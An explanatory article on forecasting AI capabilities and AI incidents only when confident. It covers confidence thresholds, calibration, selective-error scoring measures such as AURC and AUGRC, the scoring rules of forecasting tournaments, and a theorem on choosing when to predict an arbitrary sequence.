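# Forecasting AI capabilities and incidents only when confident

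## What it means to forecast only when confident

People who forecast AI are mostly asked what AI systems will be able to do by some date and what will go wrong with them. Suppose a government office asks the same forecaster one question of each kind every quarter: whether any AI system will pass a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) before the quarter ends, and whether a serious AI incident will occur. The forecaster can give a probability for both every time, or answer only when more than 80% sure of a yes or a no.

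Forecasters who answer only when confident should be right more often, because they leave out their shakiest answers. But this works only if their confidence tracks their accuracy, which may stop being true when AI development speeds up or incidents start to occur at a new rate. Researchers in machine learning and meteorology have studied abstaining for decades, mostly on problems much more predictable than AI progress. Very few have applied a confidence threshold to AI forecasts, so the case for doing so rests largely on related tests and inference.

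### The basic terms

All the examples in this table come from the same invented forecaster.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability forecast | A stated chance that an outcome will occur | "70% that some system passes the benchmark by 31 March" |
| Prediction interval | A range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability | "90% that the top score in March lies between 40 and 55" |
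| Base rate | How often an event of a given kind has happened per unit of time or use | Incidents in 3 of the last 12 quarters: 25% per quarter |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of ten forecasts at 70%, seven come true |
| Brier score | The squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged; lower is better | An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't |
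| Confidence threshold | The level of stated confidence below which the forecaster withholds a forecast | 80% |
| Abstention | Withholding a forecast on a question or for a period | At 65% the forecaster says nothing |
| Coverage | The share of all possible forecasts that the forecaster issued | 8 forecasts on 20 questions: 40% |
| Selective error | The average error on the issued forecasts alone | One of those 8 is wrong: 12.5% |

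A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is 90% confident that it won't happen, so an 80% confidence threshold allows only forecasts above 80% or below 20%.

Calibration is the most important requirement for forecasting only when confident, and a loose version of it is not enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on chatbots' confident errors, illustrates two standards of calibration with a weather forecaster. The minimal standard is that the average forecast match the average frequency of rain. The statistician A. P. Dawid's stricter 1982 standard is that, for every value of *t*, it should rain on a fraction *t* of the days with a forecast of *t*. A selective forecaster needs to meet Dawid's standard for forecasts near 0 and 1, because those are the only ones others see.

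Forecasting only when confident can go badly if the forecaster is overconfident. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the Brier score, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts did contain information. But when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and an 80% threshold would have let all of those forecasts through. The low forecasts were more reliable, with rain following 7% of those below 20%. Brier advised adjusting the scale. After that adjustment, hardly any rain forecasts would reach 80%, so the forecaster would speak up almost only to predict dry weather.

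### Chow's rule and the price of silence

The threshold rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart, and a machine could refuse to classify those rather than guess. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the design with the fewest errors at a given rate of refusal. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between errors and refusals.

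Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the rule in its modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention *c*, which is less than one half. If the best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. So the forecaster should answer when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. An abstention penalty of 0.2 gives the 80% threshold.

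A confidence threshold is less arbitrary than it looks because it reflects how much worse a wrong forecast is than no forecast. Someone who picks 80% is judging a wrong forecast to be five times as harmful. A ministry that must set a budget either way may find that having no forecast does more than a fifth of the harm of a wrong one, in which case it should want a lower threshold.

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer and reported better results with it on satellite-type imagery. Brier's rain forecasts also seem suited to separate thresholds, since the forecaster was reliable about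 dry weather but far too confident about rain.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formally defined coverage and selective error and studied which combinations of the two a forecaster can achieve. Plotting one against the other gives the error-coverage curve. Some of their results concern a forecaster who must never be wrong. Such a forecaster can keep every rule that fits the past data perfectly and answer only where all of those rules agree, which improves on the trivial solution of never answering. If the true rule is on a finite list, the share of refused cases shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of past examples. If the list is infinite, this guarantee can fail. Even for rules as simple as a straight dividing line, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the forecaster has to refuse everything.

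Extrapolating AI progress is closer to the case of the infinite list, because endlessly many curves pass through a few years of test scores and give different predictions for next year. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is in doubt for AI.

Most forecasters would accept a small error rate instead of zero, and for them refusing to forecast has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives this from Chow's analysis, in which the first refusals remove a lot of error and each further reduction requires more refusals than the last.

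### Which questions, when, and how far ahead

"Only when confident" can describe three different policies.

A forecaster can select **questions**, for example by answering for only the twelve of fifty benchmarks that seem clear on 1 January. Chow's work and El-Yaniv and Wiener's deal with this kind of selection, in which the machine picks the cases it can handle from a pool and their order doesn't matter. A forecaster can also select **times**, answering a quarterly question only in some quarters, or the **horizon**, forecasting the next three months but not the next two years. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) study a forecaster who controls both the moment of the forecast and the length of the window, and they give an error guarantee that needs no assumption about where the data came from.

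Forecasting AI only in "confident periods" means choosing when to forecast. Much of the evidence is about choosing which questions to forecast, and it doesn't automatically apply to choosing when.

A forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can look good by choosing easy ones. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a meteorological body that publishes a guide to checking forecasts, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast with high quality but little value. Choosing when to forecast partly avoids this problem because the question stays fixed, but the forecaster may still do so only in quarters when little is happening.

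The larger problem is the small amount of data. A machine that reads characters can try thousands of them in an afternoon, but three years of quarterly forecasting gives only twelve chances to forecast. If the forecaster is confident in half of those quarters, the policy has to be judged on six forecasts. A forecaster whose confident calls are right only 60% of the time would still have about a 23% chance of getting at least five of the six right, if the calls were independent, and would then look well calibrated at 80%. In practice the calls aren't independent, since one surprise in AI development can spoil several quarters in a row.

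### Two ways the world can change

A process is non-stationary if its statistical behaviour changes over time. AI progress and AI incidents are both plausible examples. The term covers two kinds of change, which affect a selective forecaster very differently. The event can become more or less frequent, or the signals can change in how well they predict it. For example, evidence that used to precede an incident 90% of the time might now precede one 45% of the time.

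Suppose the forecaster reads the news at the start of each quarter and classifies it as alarming, mixed or calm. In the past, 20% of quarters looked alarming, and incidents followed in 90% of those. Another 20% looked mixed, with incidents in 50%, and the remaining 60% looked calm, with incidents in 10%. With an 80% confidence threshold, the forecaster predicts an incident in alarming quarters, predicts none in calm quarters, and abstains in mixed ones. The table shows what happens if the forecaster keeps following these rules while the world changes.

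| Conditions | Quarters with an incident | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 34% | 80% | 10% |
| More alarming news: 50% of quarters alarming, 20% mixed, 30% calm | 58% | 80% | 10% |
| Same mix of news, but incidents follow in 45%, 50% and 25% of quarters | 34% | 80% | 32.5% |

In the second row, incidents become far more common, but the confident forecasts remain as accurate as before because the news is still related to incidents in the same way. In the third row, the frequency of incidents is unchanged, but the selective error more than triples, even though the forecaster makes forecasts just as often and with the same confidence.

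A higher frequency of incidents does not have to break the link between confidence and accuracy, but it can if incidents multiply for a reason that the news doesn't reflect. If a calm quarter used to mean odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, and the odds triple, it now means 3 to 9, or 25%, while the forecaster still says 10%. The rise in frequency has changed what the signals mean, and a forecaster who keeps reading them the old way will state the wrong probabilities, whatever the overall frequency does.

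Brier's small worked example separates two skills: estimating how often an event happens and telling one occasion from another. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. On the modern scale, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 20% every time, based on long-run records, scores 0.22. One who notices that the period is wetter than usual and says 30% every time scores 0.21. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored about 0.095. Noticing the new frequency helped a little, but most of the improvement came from reading the signals on each occasion, and it lasts only while those signals remain informative.

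Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, sort abstentions by cause. In ambiguity rejection, a model abstains because the evidence points both ways or because the model is too crude to capture the pattern. In novelty rejection, it abstains because the case looks unlike its past data, which can happen through drift over time. A confidence threshold mainly guards against ambiguity. A separate check for unfamiliar cases might catch an AI system built in some new way. It's hard to see how either would catch a familiar-looking signal that no longer predicts what it used to. The forecaster would learn of the change from the outcomes, after some confident forecasts had failed.

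### Capability forecasts and incident forecasts

How quickly those outcomes arrive depends on what the forecast is about. A capability forecast concerns a trend that evaluators measure with tests. Each new system gets a score, the scores mostly go up, and an evaluator can rerun the test if a result looks odd. A prediction interval suits this kind of question well. The main worries are a change in the pace of progress and a change in the test, for instance when its developers correct errors or the best systems reach its ceiling.

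An incident forecast predicts either a count of incidents or a single rare event, and the forecaster learns about these only through reports. The number of incidents depends on exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred, so twice as many incidents may just mean twice as much use. The reported count also depends on whether someone notices and records each incident, so a new reporting law can raise it in a year when nothing became more dangerous.

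When events are rare, a forecaster can also clear the confidence threshold without any insight. If a serious incident occurs in 5% of quarters, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance every quarter is always 95% confident that none will occur. That forecaster clears the threshold every time, with full coverage and a selective error of only 5%, but never warns anyone. The Joint Working Group's guide notes that accuracy largely reflects the most common outcome, which for rare events is usually that nothing happens. To predict an incident with more than 80% confidence, the same forecaster would have to move from odds of 1 to 19 to odds better than 4 to 1. That takes evidence more than 76 times as likely to appear before an incident as before a quiet quarter.

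Incident forecasts are also subject to a reporting delay, the time between an incident and its appearance in the public record. A benchmark result can settle a capability forecast within days of a system's release, but a mistaken forecast that no incident would occur may look correct for months until a report comes in. Until then, the forecaster has no reason to doubt the signals behind it.

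## How selective forecasts are scored

Most rules for scoring selective forecasts are meant to stop forecasters from lowering their selective error without skill, such as by answering only trivial questions. The rules come from image recognition, time-series work and general forecasting tournaments. That they also apply to AI forecasts is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject of the questions.

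### Twenty forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability of yes on ten questions about AI and 60% on ten others. If nine of the first ten and six of the second ten turn out yes, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at both levels.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance, of which nine happen, and ten others a 60% chance, of which six happen. A 90% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so that group averages 0.09. The 60% forecasts score 0.16 or 0.36 and average 0.24. The average for all twenty is 0.165. With an 80% confidence threshold, the forecaster publishes only the 90% group, which halves coverage and lowers the Brier score to 0.09.

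If conditions change so that only six of the ten 90% forecasts come true, the four misses, at 0.81 each, raise that group's score to 0.33, while the 60% group stays at 0.24. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also uses. The forecaster is now publishing forecasts that score worse than this baseline and withholding ones that score slightly better. Dropping the threshold and publishing all twenty would lower the score to 0.285.

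A count of right and wrong forecasts ignores how confident the forecaster was. If six of ten forecasts come true in each of two groups, the count rates the groups equally. The Brier score is worse for the group forecast at 90% because the forecaster was more confident there but no more accurate.

The Brier score can also penalize overconfidence too lightly. If the forecaster had said 99% instead of 90% in the original conditions, when nine of the ten forecasts came true, the score would have worsened only from 0.09 to 0.098. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which introduces a test for AI forecasters, notes more generally that a forecaster who separates yes from no events well can score well while being overconfident. A 95% threshold would admit all ten 99% forecasts, much as an 80% threshold would have admitted Brier's overconfident rain forecasts. A selective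 forecaster should therefore publish the hit rate at each level of stated confidence as well as the Brier score.

### The error-coverage curve

An 80% threshold is only one choice. A chart can show every threshold at once, with coverage from 0 to 100% on the horizontal axis and selective error on the vertical axis. The curve starts on the left with the most confident forecasts and extends to the right as the forecaster lowers the threshold.

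In the original conditions, the curve stays at 0.09 until coverage reaches 50%. It then rises as forecasts from the 60% group enter, steeply at first and more gently later, and reaches 0.165 at full coverage. This assumes that forecasts with equal confidence enter in random order. A forecaster who abstained at random would, on average, have a flat line at 0.165.

After the change, the curve stays at 0.33 and then falls to 0.285, so abstaining now removes the better forecasts. This reverses the usual trade-off, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes.

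People who compare many forecasters most often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, called AURC, which is the average selective error over all levels of coverage. AURC is 0.113 in the original conditions and 0.316 after the change.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives twenty answers, each with a different level of confidence, and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer is the most confident one, the selective error is 100% when the forecaster publishes only that answer, 50% with two answers and 33% with three. AURC, the average of the selective errors from one answer to all twenty, is 0.18. If the wrong answer is the tenth most confident, AURC is 0.038. In a toy example with twenty predictions, Traub and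 colleagues show that AURC can improve when accuracy and the ranking by confidence both get worse.

Their replacement, AUGRC, multiplies the selective error by the coverage before averaging. The product is the error from published forecasts as a share of all questions, including skipped ones. A single mistake at the top of the ranking then adds 0.05 to the score, and one in tenth place adds 0.0275. The penalty falls by the same amount with each place down the ranking. For forecasts that are simply right or wrong, AUGRC is half the probability that, of two forecasts drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it is the more confident.

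Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring a model's confidence on six sets of images, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six sets. In one comparison, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its answers by confidence. The other method made 446 mistakes, but its AURC score suffered mostly from a handful of very confident ones, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

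Some forecasting questions also have wrong labels. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had settled. The agents had recorded the wrong answer on two and had failed to void another two. Such errors may well be more common in questions about AI incidents, which someone has to settle from news reports and company statements. One error at the top of a good forecaster's confidence ranking could make their AURC much worse.

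Someone who receives an 85% forecast can still use selective error at the chosen threshold to see how often forecasts like it are wrong. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for comparing methods before anyone has picked a threshold.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) uses AUCO, the area between a forecaster's curve and the best possible curve, which belongs to an oracle who ranks the forecasts by the errors they turned out to have. At half coverage in the original conditions, the oracle would keep the nine correct 90% forecasts and one correct 60% forecast, for an error of 0.025 compared with the forecaster's 0.09. After the change, the oracle's error is 0.07 and the forecaster's is 0.33.

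| Measure, using squared error | Nine of ten 90% forecasts come true | Six of ten come true |
|---|---|---|
| Selective error at half coverage | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Error at full coverage | 0.165 | 0.285 |
| AURC | 0.113 | 0.316 |
| AURC when abstaining at random | 0.165 | 0.285 |
| AUGRC | 0.064 | 0.154 |
| AUGRC when abstaining at random | 0.083 | 0.143 |
| AUCO | 0.067 | 0.227 |

Even a calibrated forecaster shouldn't be expected to reach an AUCO of zero, because a forecaster who says 90% ten times can't know which forecast will fail, while the oracle can. Inácio and colleagues treat the oracle as the best possible result and random abstention as the minimum standard. The forecaster does much better than random abstention in the original conditions, but worse than random abstention on both AURC and AUGRC after the change.

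### Keeping the comparison fair

These numbers can still mislead if the forecaster has any say in what goes into them.

One safeguard is to fix the threshold before the outcomes are known. Someone who sees the outcomes first can try 70%, 80% and 90% and report whichever looks best. Xie and Alsinglawi (2026) test time-series models both ways in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*. When they set the threshold from the test data, coverage matches the target exactly, but they use the result only to diagnose how well a model ranks its own forecasts. For the realistic version, they set the threshold from earlier data and keep it fixed, so coverage can drift from the target. In some of their tests the model accepted no forecasts, which left no error to report. Someone forecasting AI who made no forecasts in a turbulent year would also have no error to report for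 that year, and a reader who saw only the average error over several years would not notice the gap.

The forecaster and the baseline also need to be compared on the same questions. Suppose a simple trend line gives 90% on the ten questions where the forecaster gives 90%, and 50% on the other ten. It scores 0.09 on the confident ten, the same as the forecaster, and 0.17 over all twenty. Comparing the forecaster's selective error of 0.09 with the trend line's 0.17 would suggest that the forecaster nearly halved the error, even though the two did equally well on the questions the forecaster published.

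When people bet on an outcome, market prices can serve as the baseline. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,367 events from prediction markets and scored the market's probabilities on the same events. Many questions about AI have no active market, so the baseline has to be a trend line or last year's frequency.

When a forecaster is compared with a baseline that always gives the base rate, the fair base rate is the one people could have known when the forecaster spoke. If past records show that 75% of such questions end in yes, saying 75% every time would score 0.1125 on the ten confident forecasts in the original conditions, so the forecaster's 0.09 is a 20% improvement (this proportion is called the Brier skill score). After the change, the baseline scores 0.2625 on those questions, and the selective forecaster, at 0.33, does about 26% worse.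 But if the base rate is calculated afterwards from those ten questions alone, it is 90% in the original conditions, and the forecaster's skill score drops to zero. This is because every forecast in the confident group was the same, so all of the forecaster's skill was in telling that group apart from the other.

Scoring selective forecasts also requires a penalty for each missing forecast. Under Chow's rule, an 80% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 0.2, but that assumes forecasts are scored only as right or wrong. With the Brier score, a calibrated forecaster who says *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at 80%, so an 80% threshold makes sense if the penalty is 0.16. With that penalty, the selective policy averages 0.125 over the twenty questions in the original conditions, compared with 0.165 for answering everything. If the penalty is instead 0.25, the score of a 50%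 guess, the selective policy averages 0.17, slightly worse than answering everything. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so a claim that the threshold helped means little without a stated penalty for missing forecasts.

Finally, the error should be reported with a margin of uncertainty, which is wide for only ten forecasts. Bosse and colleagues point out that telling a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one takes many questions, because each question yields a single yes or no. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 180 independent questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, cites a live test of the AIA Forecaster on 64 markets, which the forecaster's developers considered too few to show a statistically significant difference from the market.

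Related questions make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. If ten questions are independent and each really has a 90% chance of coming true, six or fewer will come true only about 1.3% of the time, so a fall from nine to six looks like strong evidence that conditions have changed. But if the ten questions are five pairs, each about two benchmarks that the same new system either passes or fails together, six or fewer will come true whenever at least two pairs fail, which happens about 8% of the time. AI forecasts are often related in this way, since one strong release can settle half a dozen questions in a week.

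Analysts often estimate the margin of uncertainty in an average score with the bootstrap. They draw thousands of random samples of questions from the record, allowing repeats, and measure how much the average score varies. When questions are related, analysts should draw whole groups, because drawing the questions one by one treats them as independent evidence and makes the margin too narrow.

### Skipped questions and late entry in tournaments

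Most forecasting tournaments let people choose which questions to answer, so they have had to deal with selective forecasters for years. The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating their honest probability. It rewards honesty on the questions they answer but doesn't correct for which questions they choose.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) and *An IRT forecasting model*, which borrows methods from educational testing, both warn about this gap. A forecaster could exploit it very easily in AI by saying 99% that some system will beat a record that the best system is already one point short of. Doing this for ten benchmarks could produce a Brier score close to zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* addresses this by comparing each score with the average and spread of scores on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality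 in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of other people's recent forecasts, and for some comparisons counts only forecasters with at least ten questions.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses a similar comparison in its Peer score. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, finds the average difference between that figure and everyone else's on the same question, and multiplies it by 100. A skipped question scores 0, which is also the average score of those who answered.

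Forecasters earn a good Peer score by knowing more than the others, which they can do while being quite unsure, so a confidence threshold doesn't select the best questions to answer. Someone who says 99% when everyone else says 98% gains about 1 point if the event happens, and expects about 0.3 points on average if 99% is the correct probability. Someone who says 60% when everyone else says 40% gains or loses about 41 points, and expects to gain about 8 on average if 60% is correct. An 80% threshold would keep the first forecast and drop the second.

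Forecasters also lose points by entering late, because Metaculus averages scores over a question's lifetime and counts 0 for the time before the first forecast. In its example, a question stays open for five days and a forecaster enters on the second. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Metaculus uses "coverage" to mean the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a forecast standing, which is the time-based version of the coverage in the twenty-forecast example.

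Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and awards prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. A selective forecaster who collects half as many points as a rival therefore gets a quarter of the rival's prize. Metaculus says it squares the sum to encourage people to forecast every question, and to do it early. It may also change the weight of questions highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

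Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* says that the Peer Accuracy ranking for its yearly medals divides the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores by the sum of their coverage, and counts any total coverage below 30 as 30. Ten fully covered questions with an average score of +30 would thus give 300 / 30 = 10. Above that minimum, waiting is no longer a handicap in itself. A forecaster who joins for the last sixth of a question and scores +30 during that time gets +5 for the question, but their coverage is also only one sixth, so the score counts as +30 for that period. Someone who forecasts only when confident would therefore do much better in the medal ranking than in a tournament.

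Metaculus adopted its minimum because simpler rules failed. It first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, and the winners were very lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered barely more than 30. The designers then added imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone had at least 40, a number they have since lowered to 30. AI forecasters often have fewer than 30 resolved questions, so a rule like this would pull most of their averages strongly towards zero.

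Scores can also mislead when questions can resolve early, as many AI questions can. "Will an AI system do X by 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until the end, so scoring only the questions that have resolved so far favors people who expected fast progress. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving yes in the first week and no chance after that. An optimist who says 99% on all ten looks very accurate for five years, because the only resolved questions are the ones that came true. Metaculus therefore counts each question in the ranking for the period in which it was scheduled to close.

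ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs for language models and human forecasters, leaves less room to choose which questions to answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the benchmark's published scoring code and data and found that a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. The benchmark replaces any missing forecasts with 50%. If an 80% confidence threshold halved the number of questions a model answered, the model would not appear on the leaderboard.

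*ForecastBench* (2024) describes the first version, which ranked entrants by average score. The current version adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts an estimate of a question's difficulty from the Brier score on that question, then adds back the average difficulty. If the confident ten of the twenty forecasts have a difficulty of 0.09 and the others 0.24, the average difficulty is 0.165. A forecaster who answers only the easy ten gets 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.165 = 0.165, the same as for answering all twenty, so choosing easy questions no longer improves the score.

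Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores into a Brier Index by taking the square root of the average, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50. Without any adjustment for difficulty, the confident ten would score 70 in the original conditions and about 43 after the change. The index isn't a percentage of correct answers. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores 51.

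For questions taken from prediction markets, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the market's error, so a forecaster gets credit only for beating the market. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. Two scored significantly better when tested individually: the median of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and an AI system called Cassi. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the 527 tests. The same caution applies to anyone who tries many thresholds or forecasters and reports the best.

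Dominus cites simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But the adjustment has limits. Dominus found that when the market's error on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so a forecaster could still gain a little by answering mostly questions on which the market is unsure. This strategy is roughly the opposite of a confidence threshold, and the 95% rule would make it hard to exploit on ForecastBench.

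Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that comparing superforecasters with AI systems is an extrapolation, because the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and AI systems are now answering entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasting services, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the objection is sound because adjusting scores is a weaker way to compare forecasters than having them answer the same questions.

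A change in the set of questions can also change a forecaster's score, even if the forecaster makes no new forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the index's reference level, which rose by more than a third as harder questions entered the pool. The superforecasters' margin over the market, measured directly, stayed the same.

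## Choosing when to predict an arbitrary sequence

Scoring rules can show only afterwards that a forecaster's confidence has stopped tracking accuracy. A forecaster who chooses when to predict can get a guarantee in advance, even if the process behind the numbers changes without warning. The guarantee comes from a theorem about sequences of numbers in general, so applying it to AI forecasts is an inference, and those forecasts fit the theorem's conditions poorly.

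### The prediction game

*High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Drucker, 2011) introduced a game in which an opponent writes down a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and may make it as hard to predict as possible. The forecaster sees the numbers one at a time and must make exactly one forecast, predicting the average of the next stretch of numbers. The forecaster chooses both when to predict and how long the stretch is. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual averages. Qiao and Valiant later determined how well a forecaster can do at this game.

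For AI incidents, each number could stand for a month, with 1 if the month had a serious incident and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster would then predict the share of coming months with a serious incident.

With eight months, the forecaster picks a block length of two, four or eight at random, divides the months into blocks of that length, and picks one block at random. The forecaster then watches the first half of that block and predicts that the second half will have the same average. Suppose the months turn out to be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1.

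| Block length | Forecast | Squared errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Months 5–8 will match months 1–4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Months 3–4 will match 1–2, or months 7–8 will match 5–6 | 0.25 or 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Month 2, 4, 6 or 8 will match the month before | 0, 1, 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

Each block length is equally likely, so the expected squared error is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if quiet months and incident months alternated, because only the forecasts with block length two would be wrong. If four quiet months came before four with incidents, only the forecast with block length eight would be wrong, so the expected squared error would still be 1/3.

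In Drucker's proof, the variance of the whole sequence is fixed, and any difference between the two halves of a block accounts for part of it, so the opponent can't create large differences at every block length. A forecaster who picks among *k* block lengths at random therefore has an expected squared error of four times the variance divided by *k*. If half the months have incidents, the variance is 0.25 and the expected squared error is exactly 1/*k*, whatever order the months come in.

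### The proof and its limit

Qiao and Valiant reach the same bound by induction, for sequences of length 2^*k*. They show that if the whole sequence has average μ, the expected squared error is at most 4μ(1 − μ)/*k*. This never exceeds 1/*k*, since μ(1 − μ) is at most 1/4.

With only two numbers, *k* is 1, the forecaster predicts that the second number will equal the first, and the bound is easy to check. In a longer sequence, let the two halves have averages μ₁ and μ₂. With probability 1/*k* the forecaster picks the whole sequence as the block, and the squared error is (μ₁ − μ₂)². Otherwise the forecaster plays the same game on one of the halves, where the bound for *k* − 1 already holds. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives at most

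(1/*k*) × [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + 2μ₁(1 − μ₁) + 2μ₂(1 − μ₂)],

which simplifies to 4μ(1 − μ)/*k*. An opponent who makes the halves very different, to ruin the longest forecast, has to push their averages towards 0 and 1. That makes each half more uniform and easier to predict.

No strategy can do much better in the worst case. To show this, Qiao and Valiant build a random sequence that is hard to predict on every timescale at once. The whole sequence starts with an expected average of 0.5, each half randomly moves up or down from that, each quarter moves up or down from its half, and so on. With eight numbers, the halves have expected averages of about 0.21 or 0.79, the quarters 0.09 or 0.91, and the single numbers are 0 or 1. Coin flips wouldn't work, because their average over a long stretch is reliably close to one half.

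Each of these moves adds a variance of 1/(4*k*). Whatever stretch the forecaster picks, at least a quarter of it lies in one block whose latest move can't be inferred from the past. The expected squared error is therefore at least (1/4)² × 1/(4*k*), or 1/(64*k*). This lower bound is 64 times smaller than the upper bound of 1/*k*, but both shrink at the same rate. That rate is slow because *k* is the logarithm of the sequence's length, so halving the guaranteed error requires squaring the length.

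### Fixed dates and fixed windows

The guarantee disappears if the opponent knows either the moment of the forecast or the length of the window. An opponent who knows the moment can flip one coin and set every later number to the result. The average is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and no forecast has an expected squared error below 0.25. If the window is always six months long, the opponent can flip a new coin every three months, so every window contains a full three-month block that the forecaster knows nothing about.

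A forecaster who chooses when to predict, but must then predict everything up to the end of the sequence, has the same problem. The opponent can use one coin flip to set the first half of the sequence, another to set the next quarter, another to set the next eighth, and so on. Qiao and Valiant show that in all three cases the error on some sequence is at least 1/64, however long the sequence is.

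Most AI questions impose one of these restrictions. The government office in the introduction asks about the coming quarter, which fixes the window at three months. A forecaster who can skip quarters still can't choose the window's length, so the theorem doesn't support a policy of skipping quarters. The question "Will this happen by 2030?" fixes the end date, which is the third case.

A forecaster who can choose the window may still be able to start a forecast only at certain moments. Liu and Qiao (2025) study this case in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*. How well the forecaster can do depends on how even the gaps between those moments are. For any run of consecutive gaps, they divide the total length by the longest gap, and they use the highest result across all runs as a measure of the sequence's effective length. The error of their strategy shrinks as the logarithm of that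 measure grows.

Being able to forecast only at regular intervals weakens the error bound by a limited amount. Over 128 months, a forecaster who can forecast every month has a bound of 1/7. One who can forecast only at the start of a quarter can apply the original strategy to 32 quarterly averages, for a bound of 1/5. One who can forecast only once a year has just ten full years, of which the strategy can use eight, so the bound is 1/3. Always predicting one half is safer than that, since its squared error never exceeds 0.25.

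Gaps that keep growing are much worse. If the permitted moments come after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 months, and so on, each gap is twice the last and the effective length stays below 2, so the error never approaches zero, however long the sequence gets. Having many permitted moments doesn't necessarily help. In a second example from Liu and Qiao, the number of moments grows quickly, but the long gaps between clusters of them still keep the error from approaching zero.

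A confidence threshold also limits when a forecaster can make predictions. The comparison with Liu and Qiao's setting is loose, because their forecaster knows the permitted times from the start, and nobody knows in advance when they will feel confident. But it suggests that a forecaster can go through one long period without predicting and still have a useful bound. If someone could predict every month for 64 months and then couldn't predict for the next 64, the first 64 months alone would still give a bound of 1/6.

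### What the theorem offers AI forecasters

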